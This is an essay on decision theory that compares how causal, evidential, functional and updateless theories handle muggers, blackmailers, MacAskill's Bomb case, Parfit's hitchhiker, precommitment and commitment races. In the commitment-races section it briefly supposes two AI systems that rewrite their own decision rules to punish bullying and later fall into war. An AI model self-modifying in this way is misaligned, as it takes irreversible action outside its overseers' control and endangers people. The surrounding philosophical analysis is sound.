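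Another reason to refuse is that the refusal itself might discourage later muggers, which can make the risk worthwhile even for a selfish person. Suppose a gangster demands $1,000 a week from a shopkeeper who expects to stay in business for another 20 years. Paying every week would cost her about $1 million. If the gangster kills 1% of those who refuse, and she values her life at $10 million, refusing once costs her $100,000 on average. Refusing is therefore worthwhile if it has more than about a one in ten chance of ending the demands. A CDT agent would reach the same conclusion. But if the shopkeeper were certain that the gangster would kill her, she should pay, because she wouldn't be alive to benefit from the savings.

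If the victim cares only about herself and will never meet another mugger, a CDT or EDT agent has no reason to refuse. An FDT or UDT agent may still have a reason, because refusing is part of the policy that had the best prospects before the mugger chose his victim. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent will sometimes do badly in the world she observes because she chose what was best across the worlds she imagined.

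This reason applies only if the policy satisfies the refusal rule, so when the policy justifies dying, few people die for it. Suppose muggers want $100 wallets and shoot everyone who refuses. In a city of ten million people who would each meet one mugger if they all paid, refusing is justified only if fewer than 100 of them would meet a mugger and die if they all refused. If more would die, an FDT agent pays too.

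### The one-dollar blackmailer and the bomb

Critics of FDT have designed cases in which loyalty to a policy is the only possible reason to refuse. Schwarz adds two conditions to his example of the blackmailer who will ruin you unless you pay $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, so he can threaten even someone who follows FDT. You are also certain you will never face a similar situation again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers.

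Someone who refuses to pay might have been less likely to face the blackmailer, but Schwarz doesn't see how that is relevant, because you can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He admits that this isn't much of an objection, since neither side can prove its case from premises the other accepts.

In MacAskill's case, Bomb, you die if you refuse to pay. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will slowly burn to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated you to predict which box you would take, and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she expected you to take the right box, so she put the bomb in the left. You are the last person in the universe and have a happy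 life ahead of you. No one will ever predict your actions again.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 to take the right box. According to MacAskill, an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. When she imagines her decision function returning "left", she also imagines the simulation returning "left", in which case the predictor would not have planted the bomb and she would have saved $100. If burning to death is as bad as losing $1 billion, a policy of taking the left box costs a quadrillionth of a dollar on average, while a policy of taking the right box costs $100.

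| Case | Cost of giving in | Cost of refusing | A refuser's risk of facing the threat, as a share of a payer's, must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwarz's blackmailer | $1 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Bomb | $100 | $1,000,000,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Mugger who shoots every refuser | $100 | $10,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The predictor in Bomb is far more accurate than FDT requires to recommend the left box. Someone who really found such a note would have much less reason to trust it. She might wonder whether the predictor existed, or whether someone had planted the bomb without predicting anything. If she had thought beforehand that there was even a one in a million chance of finding the bomb and the note whichever box she would take, taking the left box would cost her $1,000 on average, so an FDT agent would pay the $100 instead. One commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From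 Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), a defence of the theory, similarly argues that a tiny doubt about the set-up makes the left box too dangerous.

We can therefore learn little from MacAskill's case about what an FDT agent would do in a real emergency. He uses it to test a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, if you are certain what situation you are in and what you would get from each option, you should choose the option that gives you the most. Expected utility is a way of dealing with uncertainty, so in his view you don't need it when you are certain. Someone who takes the left box while certain that it contains the bomb violates the principle, and so does a victim who refuses a mugger she is certain will shoot.

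One could reply that nobody should be completely certain of anything she observes. MacAskill answers that whatever counts as your evidence is certain for you, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

### Paying a lost bet

Defenders of FDT reject Guaranteed Payoffs because an agent who follows it can't make some profitable bets. In a comment on MacAskill's critique, an editor of *Cheating Death in Damascus* imagines a good predictor who offers to bet $2 against your $1 on a fair coin. Nobody enforces the bet, so you can walk away without paying if you lose. If you win, the predictor pays only if she predicted that you would pay if you lost.

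Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you should refuse to pay if you lose the bet. As in counterfactual mugging, this policy makes the bet worth nothing to you, while someone who pays her losses gains an average of 50 cents per bet.

Other commenters point out that Parfit's hitchhiker also violates the principle when he pays the driver. Another gives the example of nuclear deterrence, where a country that would never retaliate, because retaliating could no longer help it, may be more likely to be attacked.

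These examples show that you can lose by being known to follow Guaranteed Payoffs, but not that the principle gives the wrong answer once the coin has landed. A critic can say that being someone who pays lost bets would be useful, but that paying this one is still a mistake.

Demski compares someone who complains about facing the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour, lost, and now says the bet was irrational. This comparison has the same weakness as the one with bets on a die, because the person in Bomb already knows the result when she chooses. Paying up after losing a bet is a closer comparison, because the gambler also knows the result when she pays.

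MacAskill objects that judging choices by your earlier beliefs would lead to silly results in ordinary life. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but then tasted both and found that you prefer hummus. Judged by your earlier beliefs, avocado is still the better choice. Demski answers that you should use those beliefs to judge policies rather than single choices, and the best policy was always to eat whichever sandwich you turned out to prefer, so agents who choose policies can still learn from experience.

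Another defender thinks the horror of the bomb makes FDT look worse than it should. Most people wouldn't press a button that gave them $100 but had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, the defender says, although they accept much greater risks every day. A fairer test would replace the bomb with a $1,000 fine. An FDT agent would then knowingly lose $1,000 when she could have lost $100. That is less alarming, but anyone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs would still call it a mistake.

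### Whether anyone could face the bomb

Some defenders object that critics judge FDT by situations that its followers would almost never face. A commenter on Schwarz's review argues that if the blackmailer predicted perfectly, he could not threaten anyone who would refuse, so nobody could do worse by refusing. If he sometimes errs, a refuser can do worse, but she does better more often.

Schwarz replies that he always meant the predictors to be fallible, so nothing in his examples is impossible. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. But he thinks a better test of a theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of decision problems, however those problems came about. By that test, he says, selfish CDT agents generally do better, though he admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

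Bentham's Bulldog argues that rarity is irrelevant and describes another case to which the objection doesn't apply. Everyone falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether you would painfully cut off your own leg, for no benefit, 30 years after waking. She wakes you only if she predicts you would, and her predictions are 99.9% accurate. Thirty years later, FDT supposedly requires you to cut off your leg, even though you are already awake.

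Of every 1,000 people who would cut off a leg, 999 wake up and face the choice, so nobody can dismiss their situation as a rare mistake. But their policy is also easier to defend, because only one of every 1,000 people who would refuse wakes up. Like Parfit's hitchhiker, those who cut off a leg give up something in return for the lives they have been living. A victim who lets a mugger shoot her has received nothing comparable, because her policy was supposed to keep the mugger away and it failed.

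Other defenders say that Bomb is badly specified, because MacAskill doesn't say whether the simulated person also saw the bomb and the note. If she saw neither, the predictor learned only what you would do without them. You could then take the left box when you see no bomb and the right box when you see one. On this reading, FDT and UDT agents would follow that policy, so they would normally keep their $100, and if the predictor made a mistake, they would pay it and live.

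If the simulated person did see the note, the predictor couldn't always leave an honest note and also have an error rate of one in a trillion trillion. She would be wrong every time about someone who always does the opposite of what the note predicts.

These complaints are justified, but a critic can repair the case. Suppose the predictor simulates you seeing the bomb and the note. If the simulated person takes the right box, the predictor sets up the real room the same way. If she takes the left box, the predictor leaves out the bomb and the note. This is mechanical blackmail with a different penalty. People who would take the right box always lose $100, and people who would take the left box almost never see a bomb. FDT recommends the left box, even to the one person in a trillion trillion whom the predictor misjudged.

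### Caring about your copies

*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* denies that the person in the Bomb thought experiment knows she will burn. If the predictor simulated her seeing what she sees now, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. In the simulation, taking the left box harms nobody and keeps the bomb out of the real room.

The essay supports this with a case called Identical Rooms. A fair coin decides which of two identical rooms you wake up in, and you can't tell which one it is. You may take a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You should take it, since it is worth $4,950 on average. It would make no sense to ask whether you should take the box if the coin landed tails, because you can't know that it did. According to the essay, MacAskill makes the same mistake when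 he assumes that the bomb is real.

The argument is stronger than it may appear, because someone who would take the left box almost never sees a real bomb. If she sees a bomb at all, she is almost certainly the simulation. The LessWrong user dxu argues similarly about Schwarz's blackmail case that if you refuse, you are very probably only a hypothetical version of yourself. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical.

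A commenter on MacAskill's critique explains why a selfish person could accept that she might be the simulation and still take the right box. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking the left box will burn her to death.

A UDT agent can't reason like this, because her utility function assigns a value to each complete history of the world, and nothing in a history marks one of the people in it as "me". She can want the real person to survive, but she can't want it only if she is that person. The commenter says UDT essentially forces an agent to be altruistic towards its copies. The commenter thinks this matters when advising humans, who plausibly have such selfish values, but sees no reason to build those values into an AI.

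Someone replied that even a selfish person, before she opened her eyes, would want to bind herself to taking the left box. The commenter agreed but pointed out that she hadn't bound herself, and could now say that taking the right box was rational given her values. The commenter didn't know how to answer her unless someone could show that her values were wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point about selfishness and adds that a critic can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious. You know you are conscious, so you would then know you were real. Some defenders respond that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious person would have to be conscious too. But the predictor might not simulate anyone. A commenter on the 2025 essay supposes that she instead examines your brain and works out what you would do. You would then have little reason to think you were a simulation, but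 your decision function would still determine her prediction. FDT can therefore recommend the left box even when you are sure you are real.

A street mugger doesn't simulate his victims, so an ordinary victim can't hope that she is only a simulation. If she is selfish and refuses just for the sake of the policy, the only benefits she can count go to versions of her in other possible worlds whom the mugger left alone. The claim made with the thousand-person case, that a selfish person could choose in advance to be a refuser, is therefore right. But to die for that policy at gunpoint, she has to care about herself in worlds she knows she isn't in.

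### What counts as doing better

Both sides claim that their theory makes people better off. As in mechanical blackmail, refusers can do better than payers on average across everyone, but far worse among the people who are threatened.

MacAskill finds several measures of success in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper. Sometimes they compare how much utility agents get in general, and sometimes how much an agent would average if she faced the same problem repeatedly. At one point they take into account how well she would do in worlds where she had observed something different. He thinks they most often judge decision theories by how much utility their followers get over a lifetime.

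MacAskill argues that this makes FDT a different kind of theory from CDT and EDT. In chess, checkmate defines winning, while rules of thumb, such as not bringing your queen out too early, help you win. Similarly, CDT and EDT are meant to define which act is rational, while Yudkowsky and Soares seem to be looking for the best method of making decisions. MacAskill adds that the best method for a human wouldn't be any of these theories, because nobody has time to calculate the expected utility of everything she might do. For someone facing a mugger, the best method might be a habit of handing over her wallet.

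MacAskill instead proposes applying CDT separately to acts and to dispositions. You can then approve of being someone who refuses blackmail and still think each refusal is a mistake. He sees no contradiction in this, because an act and the disposition that produces it are different things.

Demski thinks the two judgements should agree, so that the best decision procedure follows the best policies and those policies recommend the best acts. He sees an advantage for FDT here, because in many of the problems that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss, CDT and EDT agents who could choose a procedure for later decisions would choose FDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep her own. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) offers a compromise by explaining FDT's strangest advice as something like cooperation with your past self instead of as part of decision theory. A victim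 who refused to pay would then be more like someone keeping a promise than someone getting the best outcome available to her.

Yudkowsky and Soares limit themselves to "fair" problems, in which only the agent's behaviour in the problem at hand matters. This excludes worlds where someone tortures FDT's followers for their beliefs. It also excludes an example from Bentham's Bulldog, in which a predictor gives $1 million to anyone who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the reward depends on what people would do in a different problem. A mugger who robs only those he expects to pay is fair by this standard, since anyone can avoid being robbed by being someone who would refuse.

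Schwarz argues that the definition of a fair problem favours FDT because it doesn't specify what "depends" means. If one thing depends on another whenever the two are correlated, EDT agents will often do best in fair problems. If "depends" refers to what a choice would change, CDT's defenders will say that Newcomb's problem isn't fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in box B, which the agent can't control. Schwarz concludes that there is no neutral definition under which FDT always does best. MacAskill agrees that the argument begs the question, since defenders of CDT believe that taking both boxes has the higher expected utility.

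Demski concedes that the paper should have defined fairness precisely, and describes a setting where this is possible. You draw the problem as a tree that branches at every chance event and every choice, then look for the policy with the best average result over the whole tree. UDT agents choose this policy, and the tree can't represent someone who punishes agents for the theory they follow. This makes the claim precise but doesn't settle the dispute with CDT, because critics would start at the branch where the mugger has already drawn his gun.

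Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether FDT's strange advice is evidence against it, since we might reasonably expect agents who behave oddly enough to do badly in some fair problem that nobody has thought of yet. They answer that FDT agents are no more deluded than CDT agents, because in a deterministic world a CDT agent also has to imagine actions she was never going to take. This defends how an FDT agent imagines her options, but it doesn't show that she should accept death for the sake of the best one.

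They also suggest that you would be delighted to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, because its followers get more of what they want out of life. MacAskill replies that it would depend on what you knew about her world. If predictors had filled the boxes long ago and you didn't know what was in them, you might want her to follow FDT or EDT, but if you could see inside them and she couldn't, you would want her to follow CDT. A commenter disagrees and would want a child to follow FDT even then. In a city where muggers almost never misjudge anyone, a parent might well hope that a daughter leaving home was someone who would refuse. But if the same parent then saw a mugger pointing a gun at her, the parent would surely hope she would pay.

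## Precommitment and whether the theory makes it unnecessary

If muggers can foresee how people will respond, a parent can't have a daughter who refuses muggers in general but pays the one in front of her. A CDT agent has the same conflict with her later self. At home she can see that being a refuser would protect her, but she also knows she will pay once she sees a gun, because by then paying is the better act.

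A CDT agent can solve this by committing in advance to refuse. In the earlier alley example, each walk past the mugger costs a payer $100 on average and a refuser $10. Suppose a shop sold a lock that made it impossible to take out your wallet in the street, and the mugger took the lock into account when he chose his victims. A CDT agent should pay up to $90 a walk for it, because wearing it would cause the mugger to expect her to refuse. In mechanical blackmail with a perfect predictor, a similar device would be worth up to $1,000 to her.

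She has to buy the lock before the mugger makes his choice. A lock bought afterwards could only stop her from saving herself. Under CDT, an agent who could rewrite her own way of deciding should therefore give up CDT for problems that haven't started yet, but keep it for any predictor who has already made a prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares take this odd consequence from earlier writers. Some causal decision theorists accept that rational agents can be inconsistent over time in this way. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a theory whose followers should abandon it at the first opportunity is a poor candidate for the correct one.

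In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) answers a similar complaint about the view that each of us should do whatever is best for ourselves. This view can recommend becoming someone who sometimes acts against her own interests. If she doesn't change and suffers for it, she has ignored the recommendation, so her suffering is no objection to the view. Likewise, a doctor isn't to blame if she tells a patient to move to a healthier climate and he refuses and dies. A causal decision theorist can say the same of a victim who never bought the lock. But few people get the chance to buy one, and Yudkowsky and Soares want a theory that also works for someone who had no warning. They say that an FDT agent doesn't need a lock, because she acts as she would ideally have bound herself to act.

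### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a version of Parfit's desert story in which the driver wants $1,000 when you reach the city. The driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, and being left to die is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying. They know this about themselves, so they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them behind.

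| | Driver judges you correctly (99%) | Driver misjudges you (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| You would pay in the city | You get a ride and lose $1,000 | You lose $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| You would not pay | You lose $1,000,000 | You get a free ride | $990,000 |

Before the driver questions her, a CDT agent should be willing to spend up to $979,010 on a way to bind herself to pay. An FDT agent gets the same benefit without having to buy one. Being a payer is the better policy even if the driver is right only slightly more than half the time.

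Yudkowsky and Soares point out that paying the driver has the same structure as leaving the extra $1,000 in Newcomb's problem when you can see the million in box B. Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the wording of the two stories causes this. The driver story makes readers picture death, while Newcomb's problem makes them picture spare cash. Cheating the driver also means betraying the person who saved your life.

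"Functional Decision Theory" argues for leaving the $1,000 in the transparent Newcomb problem on the grounds that CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to leave it if someone warned them in time. If it is rational to bind yourself to an act, the paper argues, it should also be rational to act predictably as though you had. Real commitments take foresight and often money, so it is better to manage without them.

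The argument from information starts from the common principle in economics that a fully rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. An EDT agent violates this principle, because she would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full. Someone who gives in to blackmail has a similar reason to burn her post unread, provided the blackmailer knows she burns it. An FDT agent can read her letters because she would not give in to the blackmail.

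The argument from utility is that FDT agents almost always find a full box, while CDT and EDT agents almost always find an empty one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments are persuasive because of this one. They would probably recommend that agents bind or blindfold themselves if doing so got the agents more of what they wanted.

The hitchhiker is an easier case for FDT than the mugging, partly because an honest hitchhiker has no further decision to make if the driver wrongly takes her for a liar and leaves her to die. If a mugger wrongly takes a refuser for a payer, the refuser still has to decide whether to risk her life for a policy that has just failed to protect her.

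### Four ways to become a refuser

Someone who wants muggers to expect a refusal can arrange for others to punish her if she pays, change her disposition, change what she values, or adopt FDT. If a mugger who shoots 1% of refusers threatens her anyway and demands her $100 wallet, refusing carries an average loss of $100,000 from the risk that he will shoot, whichever method she used. The methods differ in what she would lose by paying.

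| How she became a refuser | What paying would now cost her | Is refusing the better act under CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside enforcement | $100 and a penalty of more than $99,900 | Yes |
| Changed disposition | $100, but she can't bring herself to pay | No |
| Changed values | $100 and a humiliation she minds more than losing $99,900 | Yes |
| Adopting FDT | $100 | No |

If a penalty enforces the commitment to refuse, a worse threat requires a worse penalty. If the mugger shoots everyone who refuses, only a penalty about as bad as death will make a CDT agent refuse. The critic of the thousand-person case imagined a society that executed anyone who gave up a wallet. Victims would then have nothing to lose by refusing, but anyone who met a mugger would die whatever she did. A reward could also work, such as a stipend for the family of a victim who dies refusing. The critic noted that terrorist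 organisations make similar offers. Both penalties and rewards change the victim's options, so she is no longer choosing simply between her life and her wallet.

Parfit's example of a changed disposition is an armed robbery. A man breaks into your house and hears you call the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. He says he will start shooting your children one by one unless you open your safe and give him your gold within five minutes. If you give him the gold, he may kill you all anyway, because you could tell the police about his car. If you ignore him, he may kill one child to prove he is serious. You have read *The Strategy of Conflict* by the economist Thomas Schelling, and you have a drug that makes people briefly insane. You take it and are soon reeling about the room, telling the robber that you love your children and asking him to kill them. He can't get the gold by threatening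 or torturing someone in this state, and you are less likely to note his number plate, so his best option is to run.

Parfit calls the case "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery". He thinks it is rational to take the drug, although what you do under its influence is irrational. You lose control of yourself and might hurt your children, but because you have no gun, this risk is small compared with the danger from the robber. If the robber stayed anyway, you would be unable to bargain with him.

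A convincing bluff would be better than the drug. In the alley, someone who looked exactly like a refuser but would pay if threatened would lose one cent per walk on average, compared with $10 for a real refuser. Becoming a real refuser is therefore worthwhile only if muggers can detect a bluff.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed resolute choice, in which it is rational to follow through on a plan even at a point where doing so has become harmful. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, examines several arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. According to some, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan you have settled on. This is hard to apply to a mugging, because being threatened with a gun is a very good reason to reconsider. According to others, we should evaluate ways of deliberating instead of single acts, and it is rational to follow a beneficial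 one even when you would prefer to do something else. This is closer to FDT, but a resolute agent needs to have made a plan, while an FDT agent who has never thought about muggers can still follow the plan she would have made.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes keeping CDT and changing the agent's values. Besides the proud agent, he mentions one with a "vengeful streak", whom blackmailers would also leave alone. Revenge works better against blackmailers than against muggers, because a blackmail victim who refuses exposes the blackmailer as well as herself. Someone who refuses a mugger does him little harm unless he shoots her and the police catch him. Keeping a promise also takes much weaker feelings than refusing a gunman. A CDT agent who valued keeping her word at slightly more than $1,000 would pay the driver in the desert.

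If a mugger threatens a proud victim anyway, she is in as much danger as any other refuser, but she is doing what she most wants to do. An FDT agent who refuses may have no such pride. Because she has kept her ordinary values, she can pay whenever paying is the better policy. But when refusing is the better policy and a mugger misjudges her, only her belief that refusal is rational stops her from paying.

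### Whether a useful disposition makes an act rational

The philosopher David Gauthier tried to justify a belief like hers by arguing that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is good for you to have. He mainly wanted to show that keeping promises is rational, but his argument also applies to threats.

Parfit's counterexample is set on a desert island where two people can't deceive each other. One of them owns a bomb and always carries out his threats, even when this will hurt him too. He makes the other his slave by threatening to blow up the island. The slave frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and the owner sees that further threats would be pointless. One day the owner forgets this and demands a coconut under the same threat. The other man refuses, and the bomb kills them both. Parfit thinks it was rational for the slave to become someone who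 ignores threats, but irrational to die rather than give up a coconut.

*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) recounts that Gauthier at first accepted that refusing was rational. He later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if you still have reason to believe that acquiring it made your life go better. The fatal threat removes that reason, so the man can hand over the coconut. Parfit then changes the story so that ignoring threats has already saved the man's life once, and a rescue party has just landed and would free him within minutes. His disposition has done him more good than harm, so on Gauthier's revised view he should still ignore the threat and let the bomb kill him.

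Gauthier could say instead that you should act on a disposition only while having it is good for you. The man would then be allowed to give up the coconut, but people would also be allowed to break their promises whenever they could do so secretly and quickly, which Gauthier wanted to deny.

An FDT agent might give up the coconut rather than die, because a policy can include exceptions, such as "ignore threats, but give up a coconut if rescuers have landed". If the exception would lose her only a coconut, she would hand the coconut over unless the owner almost never made such mistakes. Parfit anticipates this answer and stipulates that only an unqualified disposition would have done the man as much good. If any exception would have led to his enslavement, and the owner forgot rarely enough, an FDT agent in his place would refuse and die.

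Gauthier also made a more general argument in a debate with David Lewis about nuclear deterrence. Lewis thought it could be rational to intend to retaliate against an attack but still irrational to retaliate. Gauthier replied that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. Parfit answered that the policy doesn't require those actions. In his view, only the intention deters the enemy, and any retaliation is an unwelcome side effect of having it.

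Parfit's answer works well against a mugger who looks for determination in people's faces, because looking determined keeps him away and refusing him adds nothing. The answer is less convincing against a mugger who simulates his victims, because he responds to what the simulated victim does at gunpoint. Unless his simulation is wrong, the real victim can't deter him by intending to refuse and then pay anyway. A causal decision theorist will still say that the simulation is over by the time the real victim chooses.

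### Kavka's toxin puzzle

Parfit and Lewis both assume that a person can intend to do something that she will later have good reason not to do. The philosopher Gregory Kavka questioned this in 1983, in a puzzle that grew out of his work on nuclear deterrence. A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. You keep the money even if you then change your mind and don't drink it.

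By the afternoon you will have no reason to drink the toxin. Kavka argued that a rational person knows this at midnight and so can't form the intention. Gauthier disagreed. He thought that if you sincerely intend to drink it, the rational act the next day is the best one for you among those that fit your intention, so you should drink.

An FDT agent would probably drink too. If the billionaire judges her intention by predicting whether she will drink, she is in much the same position as the hitchhiker. If he only detects her state of mind at midnight, she would like to form the intention and then drop it. But if she can't intend what she doesn't expect to do, her state of mind at midnight depends on what her decision function will return the next day. If it returns "drink", she is ill for a day but gets $1 million.

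Someone who tries to become a refuser has a similar problem. If she expects to pay when she sees a gun, it is unclear how she can sincerely intend to refuse. But unlike the toxin drinker, who will certainly face the vial, she will probably never have to act on her intention if it deters muggers. She may therefore be able to form it without imagining the gun too clearly.

Ordinary commitments raise the same difficulty, as *A crisis of commitment* (Oxford University Press, 2015) explains. Someone who decides to quit smoking or promises lifelong fidelity can often foresee temptation, so she may not be in a position to predict that she will follow through. People make such commitments anyway, and some succeed, so commitment doesn't seem to require certainty about what one will do. But a person probably can't commit to refusing a mugger if she is sure that she will pay.

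She might find it easier if she believed that refusing was rational. Parfit replies that we can't simply adopt a belief because it would be useful. You might have to hire a hypnotist to give you the belief and make you forget the visit. A belief's usefulness also doesn't make it true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie could act rationally, the belief would be profitable but false. So even if believing in FDT keeps muggers away, that alone doesn't show that a victim who refuses is acting rationally.

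### The "great commitment"

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* accepts much of this criticism but tries to keep FDT's practical advice. Schmied asks readers to commit to always doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. He calls this the "great commitment" and considers it good by definition. Someone who makes it will act like an FDT agent, refusing a blackmailer who predicts her almost perfectly and paying the driver who brings her out of the desert. Schmied distinguishes decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, from "commitment theory", the study of how we should force our future selves to be irrational.

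Whether the commitment is good by definition depends on when you make it. If Nesov's coin has already landed tails, committing yourself to pay can only lose you $100, so a CDT agent would leave that case out of the commitment. In a footnote, Schmied answers that hardly anyone has predicted our earlier selves accurately enough for this to matter. That is reasonable for muggers, since the ones you might meet next year haven't yet decided whether to rob you. But the great commitment wouldn't turn most people into refusers, because it would have been best to commit yourself to paying unless muggers can recognise refusers almost without error.

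When the commitment does require refusal, Schmied's argument justifies making it but not carrying it out. The hitchhiker in the essay calls paying the driver "obviously irrational" and pays because anything else feels wrong. The person in Schmied's version of Bomb takes the box with the bomb out of loyalty to a past self, and couldn't live with the shame of doing otherwise. If she would rather die than feel that shame, she resembles Schwarz's proud agent, and even CDT recommends that she take that box. If she wouldn't, but can't stop herself, she is more like the man who took Schelling's drug. The earlier commitment itself doesn't make the later act rational in either case.

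Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, objected to this concession in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the essay. Dai didn't want to accept that we should force our future selves to be irrational without first ruling out a more elegant idea, that we should simply do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that rationality might have two sides, one concerned with decisions and the other with commitments. Schmied doesn't favour the new framing either, and thinks LessWrong's usual view is closer to the truth.

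### Keeping a commitment at gunpoint

Schmied says that whether people can keep such a commitment when their lives are at stake is an empirical question, but is confident that they can make it. The essay's everyday example is telling yourself at night to get up early, which can get you out of bed even if you don't feel like it. This is weak evidence about muggings, because getting up early is only unpleasant and many people still fail to do it. One reader of the essay reported that part of their brain had started trying to make the great commitment while another part was screaming that it would be extremely stupid to make it without thinking it through.

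The critic of the thousand-person case doubted that a rational person could keep a commitment to die rather than hand over her wallet. Unless someone else enforces the commitment, the critic argued, she can change her mind when she sees the gun, and she should if paying is then better for her. The proposer allowed that this might be true of humans and agreed that, if so, victims would pay.

A person who commits to refusing, but isn't sure she could go through with it, may be worse off for trying. Suppose a mugger can tell exactly how likely each person is to pay and doesn't worry about prison. Each attempt costs him $20, so he will try to rob anyone who has more than a 20% chance of handing over $100. If a woman would keep her commitment half the time, he still makes an average profit of $30 from robbing people like her. He therefore approaches her as often as someone who always pays, and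 each time she refuses, she has a 1% chance of being shot.

Half the time she loses her nerve and pays the $100, and the other half she refuses, which costs her $100,000 on average. Each mugging therefore costs her an average of $50,050, about 500 times what it costs someone who never made a commitment. This mugger would leave her alone only if she were more than 80% likely to refuse. If she always gave in despite her commitment, she would lose only $100.

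## Muggers who plan around a policy of refusal

In mechanical blackmail, you can keep the blackmailer away by being someone who refuses, because she follows a fixed rule of blackmailing only people she expects to pay. But a blackmailer who reasons as you do can also choose her policy for its effect on victims.

Suppose the mugger can choose between two policies, with the same stakes as before. If she is selective, she starts the program only when she predicts that you will pay, as before. If she is stubborn, she starts it whether or not you will pay.

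| | You pay | You refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She is selective | She gains $1,000, you lose $1,000 | Nothing happens |
| She is stubborn | She gains $1,000, you lose $1,000 | You each lose $1,000,000 |

If you commit first and she finds out, you should commit to refusing. Being stubborn would then cost her $1,000,000, so she chooses to be selective and leaves you alone. If she commits first and you find out, she should commit to being stubborn. You then lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, so you pay. Going first is worth $1,000 to either of you. But if you both commit before finding out what the other has done, you may commit to refusing while she commits to being stubborn, and you both lose $1,000,000.

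Whether an FDT agent should pay depends on why the blackmailer is stubborn. If she would have been stubborn whatever her victims were like, the letter comes whether the agent's decision function returns "pay" or "refuse", so the agent should pay. But she may have become stubborn because she predicted that the agent would give in to a stubborn blackmailer. Her policy then depends on the agent's decision function. When the agent imagines refusing, it also imagines that she saw no point in being stubborn, so it should refuse.

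Yudkowsky and Soares remark that choosing policies instead of acts can matter when several agents are involved, and this applies here. Someone who chose the best reply to each blackmailer separately would refuse the selective ones and pay the stubborn ones. This is a poor policy because it gives every selective blackmailer a reason to become stubborn.

The table seems to favour victims in one way. If your policy is already fixed, a stubborn blackmailer never earns more than a selective one, and the stubborn one loses $1,000,000 if you refuse. Stubbornness benefits her only if it changes what you do, so she would have no reason to be stubborn towards someone she knew would never give in. But she would have to work out your policy before settling on her own to know this, and she has the same reason as you not to wait.

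### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes what can happen when agents care only about the consequences of their choices, not how they came to face them. Such agents threaten people who seem likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats unless worried enough about their reputation. Each therefore wants to commit before the other does. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out her steering wheel wins, unless the other driver has just done the same, in which case they crash.

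The other side goes first, in this sense, if you learn about its commitment before making your own. If you foresaw on Monday that a blackmailer would be stubborn, and you decided to pay her, she went first even if she didn't commit until Tuesday.

It is dangerous to commit before thinking enough. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AI systems that each rewrite themselves to punish bullies severely. Because they use slightly different mathematical definitions of a fair bargain, each counts some of the other's reasonable requests as bullying. Years later they meet and can't avoid a war. Human threats are usually less dangerous because people find it hard to bind themselves. For example, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but luckily she couldn't commit to it.

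DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that being updateless only partly solves the problem of agents racing to commit first. An updateless agent, who does what she would have committed to before she observed anything, won't get stuck with a bad commitment just because she hadn't yet thought of a better one. But if the victim and the blackmailer both refuse to let the other's demands influence them, they are still playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves.

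A blackmailer and her victim may also start with different beliefs. In an invented example, you believe that one blackmailer in 10,000 is stubborn and that the rest are selective and never make mistakes. You expect to lose $100 by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so you refuse. A blackmailer believes that everyone refuses selective blackmailers, but that only one victim in 2,000 also refuses stubborn ones. She expects to earn nothing by being selective and about $500 by being stubborn, so she is stubborn. Each of you has chosen the best policy given your own starting beliefs, but when you meet, you each lose $1,000,000. FDT can't prevent this, because it determines what an agent should do given her beliefs, not which beliefs she should start with.

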